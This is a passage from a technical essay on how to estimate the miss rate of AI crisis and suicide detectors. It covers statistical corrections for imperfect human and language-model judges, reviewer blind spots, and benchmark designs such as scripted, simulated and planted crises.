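Brent and colleagues followed STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who use it report how they recruited participants, what the reference standard was, whether its assessors knew the test results, and how many people dropped out at each stage. STARD-AI, an extension published in 2025, adds items about the data behind an AI system, the system itself, and how its accuracy differs between groups of people. Almost all of these items apply directly to a crisis detector, so a company that followed them would have to state its threshold, its definition of a crisis, and the number of real crises each percentage is based on.

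The practice of confirming a result on new people also carries over. Liu and colleagues fixed their method's threshold before applying it to 22,205 students at a third university. The method flagged 17 of the 22 students whom the university's own reporting system had classed as high-risk, a sensitivity of 77%, with an exact interval of about 55% to 92%. The reference standard was different, so this result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 100%, but the 77% is a much better guide to what another university should expect.

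Clinical researchers can also measure how many people never take the test. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, a study of American Indian patients, found a completed ASQ on record for only 62.7% of the cases in which it was due. Even if the ASQ caught 97% of at-risk patients who completed it, and those who didn't complete it were at similar risk, the clinic would identify just 61% of all at-risk patients. A platform's detector has the same kind of gap if it doesn't run on voice conversations, images or some languages.

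Sensitivity figures from clinical studies, such as the 97% in the original ASQ study, are no evidence that a classifier could do as well, even if its developers trained it on the same four questions. A nurse using the ASQ asks people directly whether they want to die, whereas a classifier depends on them raising the subject. Someone who would answer "yes" to a nurse may never mention suicide to a chatbot, and no classifier that reads only their messages could reliably identify them.

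Most platforms can't copy the standard design either. Horowitz and colleagues found 98 cases among 524 patients because they deliberately recruited in places where cases were common. To find that many by random sampling, a platform would have to read a vast number of conversations. It could recruit users already in treatment for suicidal thoughts, but they may write more openly than other users, and spectrum bias would then make the detector look better than it is.

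A platform could borrow the two-phase design and invite users to a confidential interview, choosing at random from both flagged and unflagged users. This would be the only way to find people who are suicidal but never write about it. Many would decline, perhaps especially those with the most to hide, so the Begg-Greenes assumption would be doubtful. Interviews would also be expensive, though the platform could start with a short questionnaire and interview only some of the people who complete it.

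In one respect, automated detectors are easier to validate than questionnaires. Engineers can run any number of detectors on the same stored conversations, and the clinicians' conclusions won't influence any of them, whereas a patient can take the ASQ for the first time only once. Once a platform has paid for a set of verified cases, it can use them to test each new version. Each version needs testing because an update can change a detector's miss rate, while the ASQ still uses the four questions that Horowitz and colleagues chose in 2012. The set becomes less useful as people's ways of writing change, and this happens faster if engineers tune the detector on the same conversations they use to test it.

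## When the reviewers and judges are wrong

An audit counts whatever its reviewers call a crisis, and clinicians, hired reviewers and language-model judges all make mistakes. Because misses are rare, even a tiny error rate can distort an estimate of sensitivity more than sampling error does.

### False alarms that look like misses

Suppose the platform in the running example has a language-model judge read all 994,205 unflagged conversations. The judge correctly marks all 200 missed crises, but it also wrongly marks 0.1% of the 994,005 harmless conversations, or 994. The platform counts 1,194 misses, so the detector's sensitivity appears to be 800 / 1,994, or 40%, when it is really 80%.

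Taking a smaller sample leads to the same wrong answer. In a random 20,000 unflagged conversations, the judge would mark about 4 real misses and 20 harmless conversations. Even a human reviewer who wrongly marks only one harmless conversation in 5,000 doubles the apparent number of misses.

### Blind spots that reviewers share

The opposite error makes a detector look better than it is. If the reviewers recognize only 50 of the 200 missed crises and raise no false alarms, sensitivity appears to be 94%. If they recognize none, it appears to be 100%.

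Reviewers are likely to miss the same crises as the detector. A company may have trained the detector on labels from the same team that now audits it, so both apply the same guidelines and neither recognizes a new slang term. A language-model judge can also miss the same crises as the detector. If clinicians check only the cases the judge flags, they remove its false alarms but never see the crises it missed.

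The two errors can also cancel out. A judge that recognized none of the missed crises and wrongly marked 0.02% of harmless conversations as crises would report 199 misses, none of them real. The platform would still calculate the correct sensitivity of 80%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If we know how often a judge errs, we can correct its count. Let *x* be the true share of unflagged conversations that are crises, *r* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly marks. The share that the judge marks, *q*, is made up of real crises and false alarms:

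*q* = *rx* + *f*(1 − *x*)

Solving for *x* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

*x* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, *q* is 0.1201%, *f* is 0.1% and *r* is 1, so *x* is 0.0201%, which corresponds to the correct 200 misses. But *x* is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in *f* changes it a lot. Suppose the platform tests the judge on 10,000 harmless conversations and it wrongly marks 10. The 95% interval for *f* runs from 0.048% to 0.184%. At the lower end, the corrected estimate is about 717 misses, which gives a sensitivity of 53%. At the upper end, the formula gives a negative number of misses, which an analyst would round up to zero, giving a sensitivity of 100%.

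The correction works much better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a GPT-5.4 judge that assessed whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the judge correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. A test of that size can be adequate when similar pairs are fairly common, but with 3 errors in 94, the exact interval for *f* runs from about 0.7% to 9%. In the running example, that would mean 7,000 to 90,000 false misses.

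Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when it is better to use a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge than to estimate the rate directly. Suppose the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and can label unlimited cases. By their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a judge that is right 99% of the time, the lower limit is about 1%, and at 99.9% it is about 0.1%. If the rate of missed crises is 0.02%, the judge would have to be right about 99.98% of the time to help. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

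Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) before trusting a corrected estimate. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies every error. The advice is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, but a high J is not reassuring when crises are rare. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.999, out of a maximum of 1, and still produces five false misses for every real one. Comparing the judge's false-positive rate with the share being estimated is more informative.

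### Pinterest's rule for correcting

Dobi and colleagues face this problem in Pinterest's daily estimates of policy violations. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false positives. With a sensitivity of 90%, the judge would report a prevalence 90% too high. Lowering its sensitivity to 50% would still leave the reported prevalence about 50% too high. When violations are rare, false positives therefore distort the estimate more than missed violations do, and Pinterest writes its judge's instructions to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

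Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected estimate on its internal dashboards and tracks the judge's error rates separately. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's bias could be mistaken for a real trend. In the running example, the false-positive rate is over 80% of the measured prevalence. Even a judge that found every miss would have to wrongly mark fewer than about 1 in 45,000 harmless conversations to stay below Pinterest's threshold.

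When Pinterest's estimate suddenly rises, the company has the judge label the same items again and sends the ones that most affect the estimate to policy experts before treating the rise as real. The experts usually find that the false alarms are borderline content, so even these items help the company understand what users see. The false alarms in a crisis audit would probably also be borderline, since a conversation about an old suicide attempt is easier to mistake for a crisis than one about homework.

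### Measuring the judge on the right conversations

A judge's error rate varies with the conversations it labels. Suppose it wrongly marks 5% of harmless conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold and 0.05% of the rest. In the running example, with 10,000 unflagged conversations near the threshold, this again gives about 0.1% overall. Measuring *f* only near the threshold would make the corrected number of misses negative, while measuring it only on the other conversations would give an estimate of 688 misses and a sensitivity of 54%. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend having humans check a random part of the same sample that the judge labels, using the same weights. They also note that estimating a small false-positive rate requires checking many harmless items.

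The judge's sensitivity is harder to measure because the platform needs to know how often the judge recognizes crises that the detector missed. Suppose the judge recognizes 95% of the crises that the detector flagged but only 40% of the missed ones, and clinicians remove all its false alarms. It would find 80 of the 200 misses. If the platform then corrected for a sensitivity of 95%, it would estimate 84 misses and put the detector's sensitivity at 90% instead of 80%.

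Error rates can also change when a platform updates its detector. If the new detector catches more explicit crises, the remaining misses will be more oblique and the judge will recognize fewer of them, so using the old error rates would exaggerate the improvement. Fiedler shows this problem in a comparison of two language models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. When the analysis used one set of error rates for both models, it favored the worse model with high confidence.

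Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, separate two assumptions that analysts make when they apply old measurements to new data. The first, which the Rogan-Gladen correction requires, is that the classifier scores real cases and harmless ones as it did before. If this is wrong, the estimate exaggerates any change in the scores and can even reach 0% or 100%. The second is that a given score still means the same chance of being a real case. If this is wrong, the estimate hides part of a real change. For crises, the first assumption seems more reasonable when only their number changes, for example if more people are suicidal in one month than in another. Neither is safe when people start using new words for the same thing. Wu and Resnick found that the choice between the assumptions matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

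### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a judge without separately estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels every case, humans label a random sample, and the analyst uses the sample to measure how far off the judge's total is:

estimate = judge's share among all cases + (humans' share − judge's share) in the sample

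Suppose the judge marks 0.12% of all unflagged conversations as crises. In a random sample of 50,000 of them, humans find 10 crises (0.02%) and the judge marks 60 (0.12%). The judge's share is 0.1 percentage points too high in the sample, so we subtract 0.1 points from its share of all unflagged conversations and get an estimate of 0.02%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. The paper also describes a refinement that multiplies the judge's labels by a number λ to reduce a poor judge's influence.

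Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the human labels come from a random sample. Their proof doesn't establish that, for rare crises, it is also more precise than using no judge. The next table applies their formulas to a more realistic judge, which recognizes 80% of the 200 misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In every row, humans read a random 50,000 conversations.

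| Method | Approximate standard error of the missed count |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 63 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 179 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | 143 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 60 |
| Humans also read all 1,154 conversations the judge marks | 28 |

The first two uses of the judge make the estimate much worse, because they add the noise from its false alarms. Choosing the best λ makes the estimate slightly better. When crises are rare, this saves a share of the human labels roughly equal to the judge's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, which here is 80% × 14%, or 11%. The platform also has to estimate λ from a sample with only about ten misses.

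In the last row, humans check everything the judge marks, which removes its false alarms, and use the random sample to estimate how many crises it overlooked, which is about 40. This form of stratified sampling halves the standard error for about 100 extra hours of reading. Pinterest wants a judge with few false alarms because it counts the judge's labels directly, but a platform whose staff check every mark should prefer a judge that overlooks fewer crises, as long as they can read all the false alarms.

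Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference also requires the human sample to have the same share of real cases as the data. If a platform tested this judge on a set of conversations in which half were crises, then used the formula without reweighting, it would conclude that about 10% of unflagged conversations were crises. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still work, provided the judge made errors at the same rates in both sets.

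### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Latent class models are meant to estimate error rates without ground truth for any case. They treat the true status of each case as a hidden ("latent") variable and fit error rates that would explain how often several detectors agree. Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) uses two tests and two populations with different prevalence. People in each population fall into four groups: positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent numbers, for six in total. There are also six unknowns (the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population), so the equations can be solved.

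This requires that the tests be equally accurate in both populations and that their errors be independent among people with the condition and among people without it. The second assumption, conditional independence, also causes trouble for capture-recapture, and it can cause even more here because nobody has confirmed which cases are real.

Detectors A, B and C from the capture-recapture example each find most of the 600 explicit crises but only 10% of the 400 oblique ones. With three detectors, one population is enough to fit a latent class model. If the detectors raise no false alarms among a million conversations, the model estimates that there are about 618 crises and that A has a sensitivity of 89%. The true figures are 1,000 and 58%. The model in effect treats "crisis" as "explicit crisis", and it counts about 30 of A's correct finds as false alarms because no other detector flagged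 them. As before, the model fits the data closely, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, argue that conditional independence is not credible for language models, which share training text and methods. They prove that without this assumption, or some outside measurement of the models' accuracy, agreement between models is consistent with any prevalence from 0% to 100%. In their data, three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, labeled 1,000 responses for toxicity. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with about 4.5% if their errors had been independent. All three also wrongly marked the same 4.3% of the harmless responses as toxic, about 16 times the rate expected under independence.

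Statisticians have developed latent class models that allow some dependence, and *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares two families of them in simulations. These models still require an assumption about the form of the dependence.

Asking one model the same question several times doesn't provide independent opinions either. Majority voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time on both real and harmless cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that one small model accepted 79% of wrong answers when it graded a benchmark. A majority vote of its repeated judgments would have accepted even more.

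### How often language-model judges err

In *AICompanionBench* (2026), Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma tested 20 language models on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. The models had to label each conversation as one of eight kinds of harm, including self-harm and suicide, or as "no harm". The share of the 465 harmless conversations wrongly labeled harmful ranged from 3% to 90% across models.

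| Model | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (with reasoning) | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 90% |

These rates would ruin a rare-event audit, but they probably overstate how often the models would err on ordinary conversations. Ren and colleagues started with 43,851 conversation snippets and kept only those that at least four of six screening models had called unsafe, so the harmless conversations in the benchmark are ones that several models had already misclassified. One is a role-play about a human sacrifice, which some models labeled as physical aggression.

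The reference standard is also weak. One person labeled the conversations, and these labels agreed only moderately with the models' combined answer (a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The annotator then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also makes the models look more accurate because their answers influenced the labels used to grade them. Qwen3-4B had the lowest false-positive rate but chose the correct category only 53% of the time, so a low false-positive rate is not enough to make a good judge.

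Judges also differ in how many violations they miss. Dobi and colleagues compared several judges with a single professional reviewer in two policy areas. Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's in the first area and 4 points lower in the second, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher in the first and 8 points higher in the second. The single reviewer missed violations too, since a majority vote of three human reviewers raised sensitivity by about 3 points in each area.

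### Why people miss rare things

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. In the first experiment on this effect by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target, and lowering its prevalence from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If audit reviewers missed 30% of the crises among the cases they checked, the detector in the running example would appear to have a sensitivity of 85% instead of 80%.

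Experts also miss more cases when the cases are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single set, where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during routine work. A validation study that uses a balanced set of conversations could therefore overestimate how well reviewers detect rare crises in an audit.

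Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When 10% of the images showed one, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of the group will usually miss it. Auditors who want two or more reviewers should therefore treat a conversation as a possible crisis if any reviewer flags it, then have a clinician decide.

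Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection of rare targets: inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they were right. This remedy also increased false alarms.

Epping and colleagues had more success in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, where 20% of the images showed cancerous cells. Groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of these cells. When people estimated probabilities instead, and the researchers adjusted both the individual and group answers using images with known labels, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Showing people more positive examples during feedback also reduced misses but increased false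 alarms.

All these experiments used images, and reading a conversation is a different task, but it still isn't safe to assume that reviewers stay alert through 5,000 harmless conversations for each miss. The platform can mix confirmed crises into their work and measure what share they recognize. If they recognize 75%, dividing the number of misses they find by 0.75 gives a better estimate. It will probably still be too low, because the confirmed crises are mostly ones the detector flagged, and those tend to be easier to recognize than the ones it missed.

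### Disagreement about what counts

Reviewers sometimes disagree without either being wrong. OpenAI found that clinicians rating more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's responses to serious mental health situations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were judging whether a response was desirable, not whether the user was in crisis, so these figures don't measure the error rate for detecting crises. But they show that experienced clinicians can read the same conversation and reach different conclusions.

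Agreement on whether a user is in crisis would be much higher in a random audit, but only because nearly all the conversations are harmless. Two reviewers who each marked a random 1% of conversations as crises would agree 98% of the time. It is more useful to report how often they agree on conversations that at least one of them marked.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 20,000 unflagged conversations and each marks four. Both mark two of the same conversations, so six different ones are marked in total. The reviewers agree on 99.98% of the conversations. Counting only the two that both marked gives about 99 misses and a sensitivity of 89%, while counting all six gives about 298 misses and a sensitivity of 73%.

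The auditors should find out why the reviewers disagreed about the other four. If one reviewer overlooked a sentence, a third can correct the mistake. If one counts passing thoughts of suicide as a crisis and the other requires a plan, a third vote would hide the fact that they are using different definitions. The platform should then either write a clearer definition or report sensitivity under each one, and relabel the flagged conversations to match.

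### Reporting sensitivity as a range

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer offer a simple way to turn limited knowledge of a judge into a range. If its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, the true share *x* lies between:

(*q* + *b* − 1) / *b* and *q* / *a*

If the lower figure is negative, the lower limit is zero. Suppose earlier tests show that the judge that marked 1,154 unflagged conversations has a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 99.9%. There are then between 160 and 1,649 misses, so the detector's sensitivity is between 33% and 83%. If the tests could only show that the judge's specificity is at least 99.8%, the upper limit on the detector's sensitivity would rise to 100%. This calculation does not require the judge's errors to be independent of anyone else's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also starts from limits on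 how bad a judge can be, but uses them to find the single most likely estimate.

Human audits need a similar range. When reviewers find 4 misses in 20,000 unflagged conversations, the sampling interval alone puts sensitivity between 61% and 94%. If the reviewers may have recognized as few as 60% of the crises they read, the upper limit on misses rises from 509 to 848, and the lower limit on sensitivity falls to 49%. A platform that published only "80%" would hide this uncertainty. It could instead report "49% to 94%, assuming that our reviewers recognize at least 60% of crises and that clinicians confirmed all four misses." Readers who doubt the 60% could then substitute another figure.

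## Tests built from simulated and planted crises

If testers write the crises themselves, they know the ground truth and can have as many cases as they like. A few clinicians could write 100 in a few days, whereas reviewers might have to read 100,000 random conversations to find that many. But such a test measures sensitivity only on the mix of crises the testers chose, and sensitivity in use can be much lower.

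### Four kinds of test

In the simplest tests, testers write the user's messages in advance and send the same ones to every system. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) used 718 conversations scripted by licensed clinicians and crisis counselors to test 25 language models for Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data.

A script can't adapt to a chatbot's replies, so other testers have a language model play the user. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, used 157 simulated users to generate more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of AI models. Researchers who study grooming have long used adults who pose as children online.

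A company can also collect difficult conversations from its own traffic. These are realistic, but reviewers still have to decide which ones are crises, and the collection includes only the kinds of failure that somebody has noticed.

Finally, testers can insert fake cases into the stream of real ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way by occasionally projecting a stored image of a bomb or other threat into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger describe in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Of the four methods, only this one tests screeners under working conditions, when threats are rare and the screeners are tired or busy.

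### Reweighting by type of crisis

A test whose mix of crises differs from real use has the same spectrum bias as some clinical studies. The remedy is again to weight the result for each type by its real share:

sensitivity in use = sum over types of (sensitivity for that type × that type's share of real crises)

Suppose a detector finds 98% of explicit crises and 18% of oblique ones. The testers wrote mostly explicit crises, but most real ones are oblique.

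| | Explicit | Oblique | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises in the test | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Found in the test | 882 | 18 | 900 (90%) |
| Crises in use | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found in use | 392 | 108 | 500 (50%) |

The detector scores 90% on the test and 50% in use, although it is equally good at each type in both.

The real shares of explicit and oblique crises are hard to learn. The platform can't take them from its confirmed flags, because the detector finds explicit crises more easily. Of the 500 crises it found in use, 392 (78%) were explicit, and using that share in the formula would give a sensitivity of 81%. A better method is to divide the number found of each type by the detector's sensitivity for that type. This gives 392 / 0.98 = 400 explicit crises and 108 / 0.18 = 600 oblique ones, which are the true numbers.

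That method works only if the written crises are as hard to detect as real ones of the same type. If the testers' oblique crises were too easy and the detector found 36% of them, the platform would estimate only 300 real oblique crises and a sensitivity of 71%. The method also fails for any type that the detector never finds, since none would appear among the flags. A random audit could reveal those types, but if it found few misses, it would give only a rough idea of their shares.

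A test needs enough crises of each type, but their proportions don't have to match the real mix. With only 100 oblique crises in the test, the reweighted figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, even if the real shares are known exactly. Splitting the 1,000 test crises equally between the two types would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

Some evidence suggests that systems handle explicit crises better. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic that used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Distress is explicit in 77% of the conversations in DistressBench, and the example detector would score 80% on that mix.

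DistressBench also covers 23 kinds of distress in roughly equal numbers, with 40 conversations about a fear of death and 40 about suicidal thoughts. Real users surely don't divide so evenly. But the 25 models' average score for each kind ranged only from 63% to 75%, so reweighting the kinds couldn't move the overall average outside that range. The mix matters much less for these scores than for the example detector.

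### What DistressBench counted

The DistressBench scores measure how well chatbots reply, which includes much more than noticing a crisis. Clinicians wrote or edited a list of 6 to 20 requirements for each conversation, such as recognizing that the user may be suicidal or naming a particular crisis line. Three language-model judges voted on whether the chatbot's final reply met each one. The best model met 88% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the median model 71%.

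In 36,337 runs, a chatbot met every requirement for recognizing the crisis, but in 12,824 of those it failed at least one requirement about directing the user to help. The resulting rate, 35.3%, attracted the most attention. The summary of a TIME article, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), included the claim that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources." Readers could easily take this to mean that chatbots offered no referral 35% of the time.

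Rein and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 of the 12,824 conversations for any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person.

| Help offered | Share of the 200 | Implied share of all recognized crises |
|---|---|---|
| None anywhere in the conversation | 5.5% | 2% |
| None in the final reply | 18% | 6% |
| At least one requirement failed | 100% | 35% |

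Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had already suggested a way to get help but didn't repeat it in the last reply. Judging only the last reply is defensible, but a user who received a hotline number two messages earlier still has it.

The 35.3% also leaves out crises that the chatbots did not fully recognize. The calculation covered 53,475 runs, in which 25 models answered 713 conversations three times each. The models met every recognition requirement in 68% of runs. The other 32% is the closest figure in DistressBench to a miss rate, but it is too strict to serve as one. A model that gently asks whether the user is safe has plainly noticed something, but a judge may fail its reply for not naming the danger. Clinicians gave the same verdict on only 75% of the recognition requirements, probably because the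 instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to state what the model had recognized.

### Choosing difficult cases

A test is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that testers can't tell which is better. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model both scored 99.4% on prompts that combined text with images about self-harm.

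OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations chosen because its models are likely to handle them badly. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October version gave a desirable response in 91%, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the remaining 9% probably overestimates how often ChatGPT fails with suicidal users.

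The improvement between versions is more informative, and we can compare it with OpenAI's estimates from real traffic.

| Area | Undesired responses on the difficult set, August to October | Reduction on the set | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

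The difficult sets showed the correct direction of change in all three areas but exaggerated the improvement in two. We would expect this if engineers chose cases that the old version failed. Suppose two versions each fail independently in 10% of conversations. On a set of only the first version's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, though neither is better. OpenAI's selection was less extreme. Its traffic estimates also have problems; for example, the 65% for suicide also reflects safeguards added outside the model.

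In two more self-harm tests from the addendum, the share of acceptable responses rose from 87% to 93% where users expressed an intent to harm themselves, and from 81% to 89% where they asked for instructions. A language model graded these responses only for content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. A reply that overlooked a hint of suicide but contained nothing prohibited would pass, so these scores are even less like a miss rate.

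### Comparing filters at different thresholds

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, measured miss rates directly. They tested five existing filters and one they had trained, also called YouthSafe, on 2,921 exchanges between young people and chatbots, each consisting of one message and its reply. Of these exchanges, 63% were unsafe and 73% were synthetic. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity of four of the existing filters and YouthSafe.

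| Filter | Miss rate for self-harm, grooming and mental health | Sensitivity for all kinds of risk | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | Over 84% | 5% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | Over 84% | 8% | 1% |
| Perspective API | Over 84% | 23% | 17% |
| Aegis | 25% | 45% to 66%, depending on the definitions it received | 12% to 23% |
| YouthSafe | 12% | 89% | 21% |

YouthSafe missed far fewer unsafe exchanges than OpenAI's filter, but it raised false alarms nearly 30 times as often, at about 210,000 per million harmless exchanges compared with about 7,500. A stricter threshold for YouthSafe, or a looser one for OpenAI's filter, would narrow both gaps. The comparison with Aegis is fairer because, when Aegis received the same definitions of risk, its false-alarm rate was about the same as YouthSafe's. Aegis then found 66% of the unsafe exchanges, while YouthSafe found 89%.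 Even so, YouthSafe had an advantage because it was trained on material from the same sources as the test.

The miss rates in the first column also depend on a very broad definition. In one exchange that YouthSafe missed, a teenager said that bullies used to call them annoying, and the chatbot's character asked why, without much sympathy. The reply may be poor, but few people would call the exchange a crisis. Yu and colleagues also put self-harm and grooming in one category, so the 84% could be much too high or too low for either one.

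Flagging an exchange as unsafe may not be enough to trigger the right help. YouthSafe flagged 88% of the self-harm exchanges as unsafe but labeled only 59% as self-harm. If a platform showed crisis resources only when YouthSafe applied the self-harm label, it would miss 41% of these exchanges instead of 12%.

Yu and colleagues included safe exchanges, which are needed to measure false alarms. A detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of crises.

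### Fourteen vignettes or 224 responses

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's health chatbot showed users a banner with a link to a crisis line. They wrote two versions of each of seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, one with medical findings such as blood test results and one without. They then made 16 variants of each of the 14 versions by changing the patient's race and sex and adding details such as a friend's reassurance or an insurance problem.

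The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For the other ten, it did not appear in any of the 160 responses. If it appeared in every variant of the four, the overall rate was 64 of 224, or 29%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 35%. That interval is much too narrow because the 16 variants of a vignette are nearly the same case. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = number of responses / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

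Here *k* is the number of responses per vignette and ρ measures how alike those responses are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 1, the 224 responses carry only as much information as 14, and the interval for 4 out of 14 is 8% to 58%. That interval still treats the two versions of each scenario as independent, and no interval can correct for the researchers having chosen the scenarios themselves.

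Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that the banner was less reliable for patients at greater risk. It appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had thought of a method, and for three of the other eight. A difference that large could easily be due to chance.

A much stronger finding involved a 27-year-old patient who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Blood tests have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. The testers could identify the cause because they had changed only one thing, whereas an auditor who found such a miss in real traffic might never have guessed it. In every response, the chatbot still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers considered acceptable.

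Rein and colleagues ran each conversation three times and correctly calculated their main uncertainty intervals from conversations instead of runs. They did not do this when they analyzed the blank replies that one model, Claude Fable 5, returned in 7.5% of runs, apparently because of a content filter. The replies were blank in 39 of 114 runs in which a user became increasingly agitated, but in only 1 of 120 runs about planning suicide. Their significance test treats the 114 runs as separate cases, although they come from 38 conversations. The difference is probably real anyway because it is so large, and it is alarming because agitated users got no reply. In Transluce's study, likewise, the variety of crises depends on the 157 simulated users, not the 50,000 conversations.

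### Planting cases in live traffic

Planted cases can test every step between a user's message and the platform's response. Suppose a platform plants 200 fake crises through ordinary-looking accounts. The detector flags 160 of them, and reviewers recognize 120 of those. The detector's sensitivity is 80%, but the sensitivity of the whole process is 60%. The platform also learns how long each step took.

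Dividing the number of real crises the detector found by the share of planted crises it found gives an estimate of the total number of real crises. The same calculation works when auditors mix confirmed crises into reviewers' work. The estimate is too low if planted crises are easier to find than real ones. In the running example, a detector that found 90% of the planted crises but only 80% of the real ones would appear to have missed 89 real crises when it had actually missed 200.

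The quality of the fakes therefore matters a lot. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected threats look artificial, which could undermine the method. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of images representing the items screeners must find, and pooling enough results before judging any screener. A platform could similarly base its fakes on crises that the detector missed and earlier audits found, with names and other details changed.

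Fake crises can also do harm. They take up time that reviewers could spend on real ones, and a reviewer who knows that some cases are fake may hesitate when a real person is in crisis. The platform must intercept the fakes before anyone calls the police, and remove them from its published counts. Outsiders can run such tests only on a small scale, as when the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers checked whether ChatGPT alerted parents.

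### Unrealistic users and recognizable tests

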